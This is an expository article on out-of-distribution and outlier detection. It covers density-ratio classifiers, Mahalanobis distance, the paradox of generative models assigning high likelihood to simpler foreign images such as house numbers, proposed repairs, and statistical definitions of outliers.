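A classifier trained to separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution examples learns the ratio of their densities without estimating either one. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that p(x) is a special case of this ratio, because a perfect density model ranks inputs the same way as a perfect classifier trained to separate the training data from uniform noise. They see this as one reason density scores work badly on images. A classifier that learns to tell photographs of certain objects from noise is unlikely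 to learn much about photographs of other objects.

They trained networks with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the only source of foreign examples. The table shows each detector's FPR95.

| Detector | OpenImages | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier | 63.7% | 47.9% | 50.0% | 60.4% |
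| Mahalanobis distance | 55.1% | 21.0% | 49.0% | 57.2% |
| Discriminator (in-distribution or foreign) | 0.04% | 4.7% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Discriminator times label confidence | 0.6% | 8.6% | 0% | 58.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 0% | 54.1% |

The discriminator shares its network with a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It was almost perfect on new images from OpenImages and did well on house numbers and classrooms, but it did worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-100. A discriminator estimates the best ranking for the foreign distribution it was trained on, and that ranking can be bad for a different one. Multiplying this discriminator's output by the classifier's label confidence made detection slightly worse on OpenImages but much better on CIFAR-100.

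The Mahalanobis distance results came from a network published by the method's developers, so differences in architecture and training may explain part of the gap between this method and the others. The method used OpenImages only to tune the perturbation and the layer weights.

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier itself to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it gets a foreign image. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive what a perfectly trained classifier of this kind would output for K classes:

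P(label) = a · b + (1 − a)/K

Here a is the probability that the image is in-distribution, and b is the probability of the label given that the image is in-distribution. With ten classes, an image that is certainly in-distribution but ambiguous (a = 1, b = 0.55) gets a confidence of 0.55. An image with an obvious label but a 50% chance of being out-of-distribution (a = 0.5, b = 1) also gets 0.55. Low confidence can therefore mean that the label is uncertain, that the image may be out-of-distribution, or both.

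Li and colleagues gave a classifier an extra class for foreign images and found that its performance also depended on the foreign examples used in training. They trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines than to cups. In another experiment, Outlier Exposure improved the detection of most kinds of foreign images but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced images of familiar classes. Training a classifier to be uncertain about unusual images can therefore be counterproductive if users want it to label a blurred dog correctly.

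Unlabelled inputs from actual use can also help to estimate the ratio. If a share π of these inputs is foreign, their density relative to the training data is

(1 − π) + π · q(x)/p(x)

which rises with q(x)/p(x). A classifier that separates the unlabelled inputs from the training data therefore learns the best ranking without anyone having to identify the foreign inputs. But if only one input in a thousand is foreign, the relative density is 1.006 where q/p is 7.4 and 0.999 where q/p is close to zero. Estimating such a small difference takes a lot of data.

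### Three different questions

Li and colleagues make the strongest case against equating the two tests. They argue that using a classifier trained only on in-distribution data to detect out-of-distribution inputs is fundamentally flawed, and that better scores or larger networks cannot fix it. Feature-based methods measure whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, and output-based methods measure whether its prediction among the known labels is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

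Out-of-distribution inputs can have features typical of in-distribution data. In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified 95% of test images correctly, but the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the in-distribution images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This is another case of feature collapse, since training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

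However, a better test could achieve an AUROC above 0.537 with these features. If dogs had exactly the same features as cats and the three training classes were equally common, q/p would be 3 for anything with the features of a cat and zero for everything else. The best test would therefore treat every cat as suspicious. Its AUROC would be 0.83, because a dog would score higher than every airplane and truck and tie with every cat. Few users would want such a detector, but knowing q can improve the AUROC even when features cannot distinguish a foreign class from a familiar one.

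Label uncertainty can be high for in-distribution images and low for out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label, and networks were considerably more uncertain about these than about other in-distribution photographs. When Li and colleagues compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the standard 1,000, uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also often confident about out-of-distribution images of striped patterns, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

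The same problem appeared in text. BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, was 96% accurate on its own test data. The OOD test used SNLI, a dataset for the same task based on image captions. BART's uncertainty scores had an FPR95 of at least 95% on it, which is about as bad as guessing. The scores are not necessarily at fault, because BART should be confident about the captions if it is usually right about them. But the result supports the claim that foreign origin and label uncertainty are different things.

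### Two kinds of Mahalanobis error

Li and colleagues also studied why the Mahalanobis distance fails. Using features from four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, they compared the distance with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution features and tested on new examples. The oracle in effect estimates the ratio q/p in feature space, using out-of-distribution examples that a real detector would not have.

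Li and colleagues call the error that remains even for the oracle "indistinguishable features". On difficult foreign datasets, the oracle could not separate all foreign images from ordinary ones. They consider this error irreducible for any method that uses the same features. That may be too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

A second part of the error comes from "irrelevant features". In one experiment, principal component analysis was applied to the in-distribution and foreign features together, and the main 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions were kept, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the distance and the oracle. The features of these networks therefore contained most of the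 information needed to detect the foreign images, but the distance gave too much weight to directions in which those images did not differ from the in-distribution ones.

The best directions depended on the out-of-distribution data. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it considerably worse on a set of textures and on the nature photographs of iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data. On the transformers, it was barely better than the plain distance, or worse. This is expected from the Neyman–Pearson argument, since p alone cannot determine which directions matter for an unknown q.

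### Better density models, worse detectors

Something similar to the example with the adjustable mean happens with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. The model fitted new in-distribution images worse and worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

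Shrinkage changes the covariance in a similar way to reduce estimation error. Here, however, detection kept improving even as the density estimate got worse, so reducing estimation error cannot be the main explanation. The ordinary distance gives less weight to directions with little variance, which apparently were of little use for detecting ImageNet-OOD. They can be useful for other out-of-distribution data, though, and in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments they were the most useful directions for detecting house numbers.

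Models of whole images gave similar results. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP, a network that computes an exact density for each image, on celebrity photographs. As the model grew, it assigned higher densities to new celebrity photographs but eventually became worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures from noisy versions even though it had never trained on textures.

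Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why a perfect density model can be unhelpful for out-of-distribution detection. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of every breed therefore rates a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. This difference is accurate but useless for detecting airplanes. A model that only distinguished dogs, cats and everything else would describe the data less well but detect airplanes better. How much detail the model should capture depends on what the user considers out-of-distribution.

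### Epistemic uncertainty fades as data grow

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty, like label uncertainty, is a poor test for out-of-distribution inputs, even though one might expect it to be high far from the training data. Their reason is that epistemic uncertainty disappears as the amount of training data grows, whereas out-of-distribution inputs continue to exist. With unlimited in-distribution data, a model would be completely sure of its parameters, but someone could still show it a picture of an unfamiliar object.

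One experiment used a Bayesian linear layer on top of a fixed network, trained to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a layer with a single setting of the weights. Since more data made detection worse, the method must be measuring something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution.

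The result depends partly on the linear layer. Like the straight line fitted to two clusters, the layer uses every training example for every prediction, so its uncertainty falls everywhere as the training set grows. Local averaging's uncertainty would also eventually disappear wherever p(x) is above zero, but it could not make a prediction where p(x) is zero, however large the training set.

Epistemic uncertainty fades as the training set grows, which is an argument against using it to detect foreign inputs. This argument does not apply to density as an OOD score, because −log p(x) does not fade.

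### Why the density test can still be useful

Li and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on features and outputs sometimes achieve reasonable results on benchmarks. In Morteza and Li's comparison on six foreign datasets, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.83 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.91 and 0.76 for softmax confidence. An unusual feature vector can therefore be good evidence that an input is foreign, even though being unusual and being foreign are different properties. But benchmarks show this only for the kinds of foreign inputs they contain.

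Broad pre-training also helps, because a network trained on many kinds of images learns more features that could distinguish a foreign class. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 77% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and 56% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. On iNaturalist, the corresponding rates were 70% and 45%. Li and colleagues agree that pre-training is useful but estimate that indistinguishable features alone keep even this transformer's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. They also note that some of the best networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD, so their pre-training data already included the "foreign" classes.

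If users know nothing about the foreign inputs, assuming a flat q also helps limit how many of them the detector accepts. If q(x) never exceeds some value M, the share of foreign inputs that a detector accepts is at most M times the volume of the region it accepts. Of all the regions that contain 95% of the training distribution, the one above a density threshold has the smallest volume, so the density test gives the lowest such bound. In the bell-curve example, the accepted region is 3.92 units long, so with M = 0.1 the test accepts at most 39% of foreign inputs, wherever they are. The ratio test for N(2, 1) has no such guarantee because it accepts everything below 1.64, including an input at −100.

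El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, study such worst cases as a game in which an adversary chooses the foreign distribution q. They find that a detector can do better by making some decisions at random than by following a fixed rule, so the density test is not always the best response even when q is unknown.

Li and colleagues write that, in general, we can't infer anything about the ratio q(x)/p(x) from p(x) alone. But if q(x) is never higher than M, the ratio can't be higher than M/p(x). A high training density is then evidence that an input is ordinary, while a low density only means that the ratio could be high. For example, if p = N(0, 1) and q = N(2, 1), M is 0.4. At x = 0, the ratio can be at most 1, and it is actually 0.14. At x = −3, it could be as high as 90, but it is actually 0.0003.

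This bound is useful only if M is fairly small. In high dimensions, even mildly concentrated foreign inputs make M enormous. If they are spread evenly over a cube half as wide as the original, their density is twice as high in one dimension but 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as high in 100 dimensions. Foreign inputs can then greatly outnumber training inputs even where the training density is high.

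## Why can foreign inputs receive high density?

A region can have a high density but so little volume that its total probability is practically zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why this happens with foreign images, and more than one can be true.

### House numbers and photographs

Until 2018, many researchers expected generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images and can produce new ones, to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this mainly with Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector of the same size, which should follow a standard Gaussian. Its log density has two terms:

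log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density of the vector. The second, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches the space around x.

They trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and another on FashionMNIST pictures of clothing. The table gives the average bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in an image. A lower value means a higher density.

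| Training data | Training images | New images from the same source | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The first gap is only 1.075 bits per value, but each image has 3,072 values, so a typical house-number image has about 2³³⁰², or 10⁹⁹⁴, times the density of a new CIFAR-10 photograph. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 for this pair, far worse than guessing.

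Two other kinds of model gave the same result: a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which approximates the density. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. Averaging five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The volume term produced the house numbers' advantage, but a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image still gave them a higher density.

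To explain this, they approximated the log density by a quadratic function around the mean of the data. If the training and foreign images have the same mean, the foreign images' average log density is higher by about

½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)]

Here H is the curvature of the log density at the mean, and Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariances of the foreign and training images. The log density curves downwards in the constant-volume Glow, so foreign images with smaller variances get a higher density, whatever the network's weights. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. Their distribution sits inside that of the photographs, like the foreign inputs concentrated in a smaller cube.

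The approximation is crude, but it predicts that reducing an image's variance will raise its density. Moving every pixel closer to mid-grey reduces the variance, and this raised the density of both photographs and house numbers.

### The typical set

Values near the mean of a bell curve are common in one dimension but practically never occur in 1,000 dimensions. For a standard Gaussian with 1,000 features, the squared distance from the centre, D², has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45. D² is zero at the centre, so the density there is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷, times that of a typical sample. But halving the distance from the centre divides the enclosed volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which outweighs the increase in density. Nearly all the probability is therefore in a thin shell at a distance of about √1000 ≈ 31.6, called the distribution's typical set.

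Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that foreign images can have high density because they lie outside the model's typical set, as the centre of the Gaussian does. This would also explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers despite giving them high density. They therefore test for densities that are too high as well as too low, and accept an input if

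|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

Here H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. For the Gaussian, the condition becomes ½|D² − d| ≤ ε. With 1,000 features, a test that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs accepts D² between about 912 and 1,088. If foreign inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation, their D² is about 250. A one-sided density test accepts nearly all of them, while the two-sided test rejects them.

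The method estimates H from the training images and sets ε using held-out images. It can also test a batch of images by averaging their log densities, which reduces random variation. The table gives the share of foreign batches the method detected while falsely flagging at most 5% of ordinary batches.

| Model and training data | Foreign images | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
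| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test fails when foreign and ordinary images have similar densities, as in the last row. For a Glow trained on celebrity photographs, the average log density of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than that of new celebrity photographs, so no threshold could have worked. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) also objects that in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely ordinary or entirely foreign.

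Even with a perfect model, an atypical input can have a typical density. In the Gaussian example, an input with one feature at 31.6 and the other 999 at zero has a D² of almost 1,000. The two-sided test accepts it, although one feature is more than 31 standard deviations from its mean.

Zhang and colleagues consider the choice of the typical set arbitrary. The ball with D² below about 1,075 also contains 95% of the Gaussian's probability mass and includes the centre. The two regions differ mainly where ordinary inputs almost never fall, so p(x) gives no reason to prefer the shell. Rejecting the centre helps only if foreign inputs are likely to be there, which is an assumption about q(x).

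In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend the typical-set explanation. They take the success of their own outlier test as a sign that a model can be well calibrated even if its density fails to detect outliers.

### The choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density can be misleading in any number of dimensions, even if the model is perfect. If an invertible function f converts x to new coordinates, the density becomes

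p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing a region raises its density. Suppose incomes, measured as multiples of the median, follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm has slope 1/x at income x, so taking logarithms divides the density by 5 at an income of 0.2 and doubles it at an income of 2.

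| Income | Density of income | Density of log income | Density of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1 |

A density test on incomes rejects 2 before 0.2, while a test on their logarithms rejects 0.2 first. The last column replaces each income with its rank, the share of people who earn less, which is 0.05 for an income of 0.2 and 0.76 for an income of 2. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every income has the same density in that column.

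Le Lan and Dinh do the same in many dimensions by replacing each coordinate with its rank among inputs that share the same earlier coordinates. Under weak assumptions, this makes the density 1 everywhere, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish any two inputs. The map is invertible, so it loses no information. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, the densities of any two points can be swapped without changing the overall distribution. A flow that turns its training data into a perfect Gaussian could therefore still put a foreign image where an ordinary one belongs.

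Their argument assumes that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a continuous invertible change of representation should not affect the result of anomaly detection. The reason is that whether an object is anomalous does not depend on how it is recorded. A dog remains a dog whether its photograph is stored as a bitmap or in another format. Density violates this invariance principle, but the ratio q(x)/p(x) satisfies it because the change of representation divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels.

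If we reject the principle and treat some coordinates as better than others, choosing coordinates amounts to choosing q. This is because the low-density test is the best possible one when q is flat, and whether a distribution is flat depends on the coordinates. For example, a distribution that is flat over incomes is not flat over their logarithms.

In an example from Le Lan and Dinh, most pixels in an image are shades of near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a human, but their colours vary so little that they have the same density as the near-black ones. A density test would reject only the dark grey pixels, which are almost impossible to see.

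These results prove that a perfect density can fail, but they do not explain why the density of pixels favours house numbers in particular.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in how a flow computes its density. Many flows consist of coupling layers, each of which leaves part of the image unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

y = (x + t) · exp(s)

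A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the visible pixels, which the layer leaves unchanged. The volume term is the sum of s, so large values raise the density. But they also magnify x + t, which lowers the Gaussian density unless −t is close to the hidden pixels x. The density is therefore high when the layer can accurately predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. If the prediction errors are half as large, the layer can double the scale, which adds one bit per hidden pixel to the log-density.

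In a common design, the visible and hidden pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the network can predict a hidden pixel without recognising what the image shows. A flow trained only on images of clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well.

When Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the image instead, the first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom. Later layers can reconstruct the hidden half because the first layer encodes information about one half in the other, and the next layer uses it.

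If this explanation is right, making such predictions harder should improve detection. Adding a bottleneck, which limits how much information the networks for s and t can pass on, improved detection for a flow trained on clothing. Training flows on features that represent an image's content, instead of on its pixels, also improved detection. This result fits both this explanation and the one based on coordinates.

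### Simple images

Images with smooth areas are easier to predict, so simple images in general should have higher density. Serrà and colleagues tested this by training a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and comparing the densities it gave to images from 12 datasets. Single-colour images had the highest density, followed by three sets of greyscale images with large black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest.

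They then made the noise gradually simpler by averaging it over larger and larger blocks. The density rose each time, although none of these images looked like a CIFAR-10 photograph. They also estimated each image's complexity from its size after lossless compression, such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log density and compressed size was below −0.9. Compressed size alone would detect foreign images about as well as the density does.

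A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give an image high density only if similar images are common in CIFAR-10. The strong correlation suggests that these models learned something closer to a general-purpose image compressor.

Complexity also explains why the effect occurs in only one direction. House numbers are simpler than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a model trained on the photographs assigns house numbers a higher density than the photographs, but the reverse does not happen when the model is trained on house numbers.

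### Estimation error

The high density a model assigns to house numbers could be correct or a mistake. Zhang and colleagues think it is a mistake, because no one would expect to find a house number among CIFAR-10 photographs, however many one collected. If they are right, the true density of house numbers is zero, and a perfect model would detect every one. If house numbers occurred in the true distribution, no test could separate the two datasets perfectly.

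Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the true density positive everywhere. But a positive density can still be extremely low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and an image of a house number differs from the nearest photograph by 30 grey levels in each of its 3,072 values. Its density is then about e^(1,400,000) times lower than the photograph's. In pixel coordinates, estimation error is therefore the more plausible explanation.

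A model can greatly overestimate the density of foreign inputs while assigning them very little total probability. In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, a Glow model trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new house numbers, while one trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389, a difference of about 1,020 bits per image. If the house-number model is accurate, the CIFAR-10 model would generate a house number roughly once in 10³⁰⁷ samples.

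Training barely penalizes a model for giving foreign inputs high density. If a model trained on photographs assigns a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁷ to images of house numbers, moving that probability to photographs would improve the fit to the training data by a similarly tiny amount. Kirichenko and colleagues argue more generally that many different distributions fit the training data equally well, so the model's architecture determines which one it learns. They also found that flows have the capacity to separate two datasets when explicitly trained to give one high density and the other low density.

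So estimation error is also compatible with one version of the typical-set explanation. House numbers can have a density that is far too high and still lie outside the model's typical set, which is why the model never generates them.

### Thin regions with high density

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) examines how a model can assign foreign images high density but little probability. It assumes that ordinary and foreign images lie on separate surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. Local intrinsic dimensionality is lower around simple images.

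Suppose images have 100 values. Near a photograph, the model's distribution has a standard deviation of 1 in 60 directions and 0.01 in the other 40. Near a house number, the standard deviation is 1 in 50 directions and 0.01 in the other 50. Reducing the standard deviation in one direction from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the density by 100, because the same probability fits into a hundredth of the width, so the ten additional narrow directions multiply it by 10²⁰. Even if the model assigns 10¹⁵ times less probability to the region around house numbers, the density there is still 100,000 times higher than near the photograph.

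This explanation predicts that the reversal happens only when the foreign images are simpler than the training images, which fits the results for house numbers. It also suggests rejecting inputs that have high density but low intrinsic dimension. This test cannot detect foreign images that are about as complex as the training images and have similar density.

The reversal may be mostly a problem with images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tabular data. Tables usually have far fewer dimensions than images, and they have no neighbouring pixels that a model could use to predict each other.

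### Background models

Several repairs compare the model's density with that of a second model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) developed one for identifying bacteria from DNA, where general background statistics strongly affected the density. A second model learns these statistics from randomly altered training data, and the score is

log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If the density is the product of a background part and a content part, and both models describe the background equally well, the background cancels in the ratio of their densities. A low ratio then means that the content is unusual. The relative Mahalanobis distance applies a similar idea to features.

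The background model takes the place of q in the likelihood ratio, so the method works best if foreign inputs resemble altered training data. Users also have to choose how strongly to alter the data. Serrà and colleagues point out that the method needs a separately trained background model for each type of training data.

### Correcting for complexity

Serrà and colleagues replace the background model with an ordinary image compressor. Their score is

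S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A higher score means that the image is more likely to be foreign. Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits for a photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 5 and 3. The scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number is now the more suspicious image. The assumption is that, relative to the compressor, the model does better on familiar images than on foreign ones.

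The table gives AUROCs for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Other images | Density alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

The correction works very well on simple images but less well on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs. The comparison also used the model's own training images as the in-distribution set. The AUROC in the last row should be 0.5, so some of the apparent success comes from distinguishing training images from new ones. With a PixelCNN++ model, the correction barely raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 (from 0.526 to 0.535) and lowered it on TinyImageNet (from 0.642 to 0.589).

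A repair can also damage detection that already worked. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared AUROCs for a VAE trained on clothing:

| Foreign images | Density alone | Background ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Japanese characters | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
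| Scenes (LSUN) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both repairs fixed the failure on digits. But the background ratio was almost useless on house numbers, and the complexity correction was almost useless on scenes and noise, although the plain density had detected all three almost perfectly. One would expect this if each repair replaces one assumption about foreign inputs with another.

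### Recent repairs

Diffusion models have the same bias towards simple images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the parts of the density estimate that come from low noise levels. It corrected for this with another likelihood ratio and reported results comparable to the best generative-model methods. Plain density is still unreliable in newer models. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model failed on textures.

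Work from 2026 still treats density alone as unreliable. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a fix that trains several generative models and penalises inputs to which they assign different densities. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the fix's reported performance. *The Signal in the Noise* instead tests whether the model's internal representation of an input fits the expected distribution. Such a test could catch the input with one feature at 31.6 and 999 at zero, because the individual values do not look like draws from a bell curve.

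*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) objects that existing fixes reduce each input to one or a few numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution from many simpler ones, and keeps the likelihoods from all the circuit's parts. However, the method tests batches instead of single inputs, so it works only if users know which inputs belong together.

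Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, keeps the trained flow and changes its inputs. The method compares each image with stored training images and perturbs the image more strongly the less it resembles them. Perturbed images are more complex and get lower density, so foreign images receive lower density than ordinary ones. The method also worked when the flow received only noise instead of the image, so in that case the information about which images are foreign must come from the comparison with the stored images.

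## Is a point in a low-density region an outlier?

A point in a low-density region is an outlier by some definitions but not by others. Low density means that few training examples lie near the point. Calling the point an outlier often also implies that it may have come from a different distribution than the training data, which density alone cannot establish.

### Extreme values and contaminants

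Hawkins (1980) defines an outlier as an observation that differs so much from the others as to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Frank Grubbs's 1969 definition, also quoted in Zimek's *There and Back Again* (2012), requires only that the observation appear to deviate markedly from the rest of its sample. Grubbs allowed that such an observation might be an extreme result of ordinary randomness.

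The suspicion in Hawkins's definition can be wrong. According to *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), Hawkins distinguished between outliers that come from a contaminating distribution and outliers that are extreme draws from a single heavy-tailed distribution, in which values far from the centre are fairly common.

*On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020) describes a similar distinction made by the statisticians Vic Barnett and Toby Lewis. An extreme value comes from the main population but falls in the tail of its distribution, while a contaminant comes from a different distribution. An outlier may be either, and some contaminants look ordinary enough that they are not outliers.

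Some sources don't distinguish between these terms. The entry *Outlier* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives "contaminants" as another name for outliers. In *Concepts of outlyingness for various data structures*, Gather, Kuhnt and Pawlitschko describe "outlier" as probably one of the vaguest terms in statistics.

### Outliers defined by region

Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, call an observation an outlier if it lies in an "outlier region", whatever its origin. They define this region relative to a model of the good observations. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) reviews the version for Gaussian data with several features, in which the region contains every point whose squared Mahalanobis distance D² exceeds a cutoff that a share 1 − α of the good observations stay below. This region has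 low density, so by this definition a point in a low-density region is an outlier.

The cutoff depends on the number of observations, n. Davies and Gather choose α so that the chance of finding any outlier in a clean sample stays fixed as n grows. For a single normally distributed feature, keeping this chance at 5% requires a cutoff of 3.5 standard deviations for 100 observations and 4.6 for 10,000. A value 4 standard deviations from the mean is therefore an outlier in the smaller sample but not in the larger one, although its density is the same in both.

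Herrmann, Pfisterer and Scheipl (2022), in *A geometric framework for outlier detection in high-dimensional data*, use separate terms for the two meanings of "outlier". They assume the ordinary data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the recorded data. A "distributional outlier" lies on this surface but outside the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the distribution. A "structural outlier" comes from another process and lies off the surface. Among photographs of cats and dogs, a hairless dog might be a distributional outlier and an airplane a structural one.

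This framework needs only a measure of distance between observations, so it also works for curves and shapes, which often have no probability density. A contaminant that lands in the middle of the main surface is not an outlier of either kind. A structural outlier must both come from another process and look different.

### Origin and density

Osborne and Overbay (2004), in *The power of outliers (and why researchers should ALWAYS check for them)*, describe a survey of nurses' hourly wages, which averaged about $12 with a standard deviation of about $2. One nurse reported earning $42,000 an hour, apparently her annual salary. The database also included nurses who had moved into hospital administration, although the researchers were interested in floor nurses. The table adds three invented wages to show how origin and density can combine:

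| | High density | Low density |
|---|---|---|
| **From the population under study** | Floor nurse earning $12 | Floor nurse earning $20 |
| **From another source** | Administrator earning $13 | Annual salary of $42,000 recorded as an hourly wage |

A density test separates the columns, but determining a point's origin would require separating the rows. For the cat and dog classifier, the four cells could contain a tabby cat, a hairless dog, a wolf that looks like a husky, and an airplane.

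Contaminants that look ordinary can outnumber those that stand out. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) simulates 500 observations, 40 of them from a contaminating distribution. Only 16 of the 40 fall outside the range of the genuine data. According to the paper, the other 24 are impossible to distinguish from genuine observations. In real data, masking can also hide contaminants.

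A density test can even accept false data and flag accurate data. Osborne and Overbay note that if nearly all teenagers under-report a sensitive behaviour, the few honest answers may look like outliers.

### How many flagged inputs are foreign?

Even a good detector does not reveal how likely a flagged input is to be foreign, because this also depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose a density threshold flags 5% of in-distribution inputs and 90% of foreign ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 inputs:

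| Share of inputs that are foreign | Foreign inputs flagged | In-distribution inputs flagged | Foreign share of flagged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |

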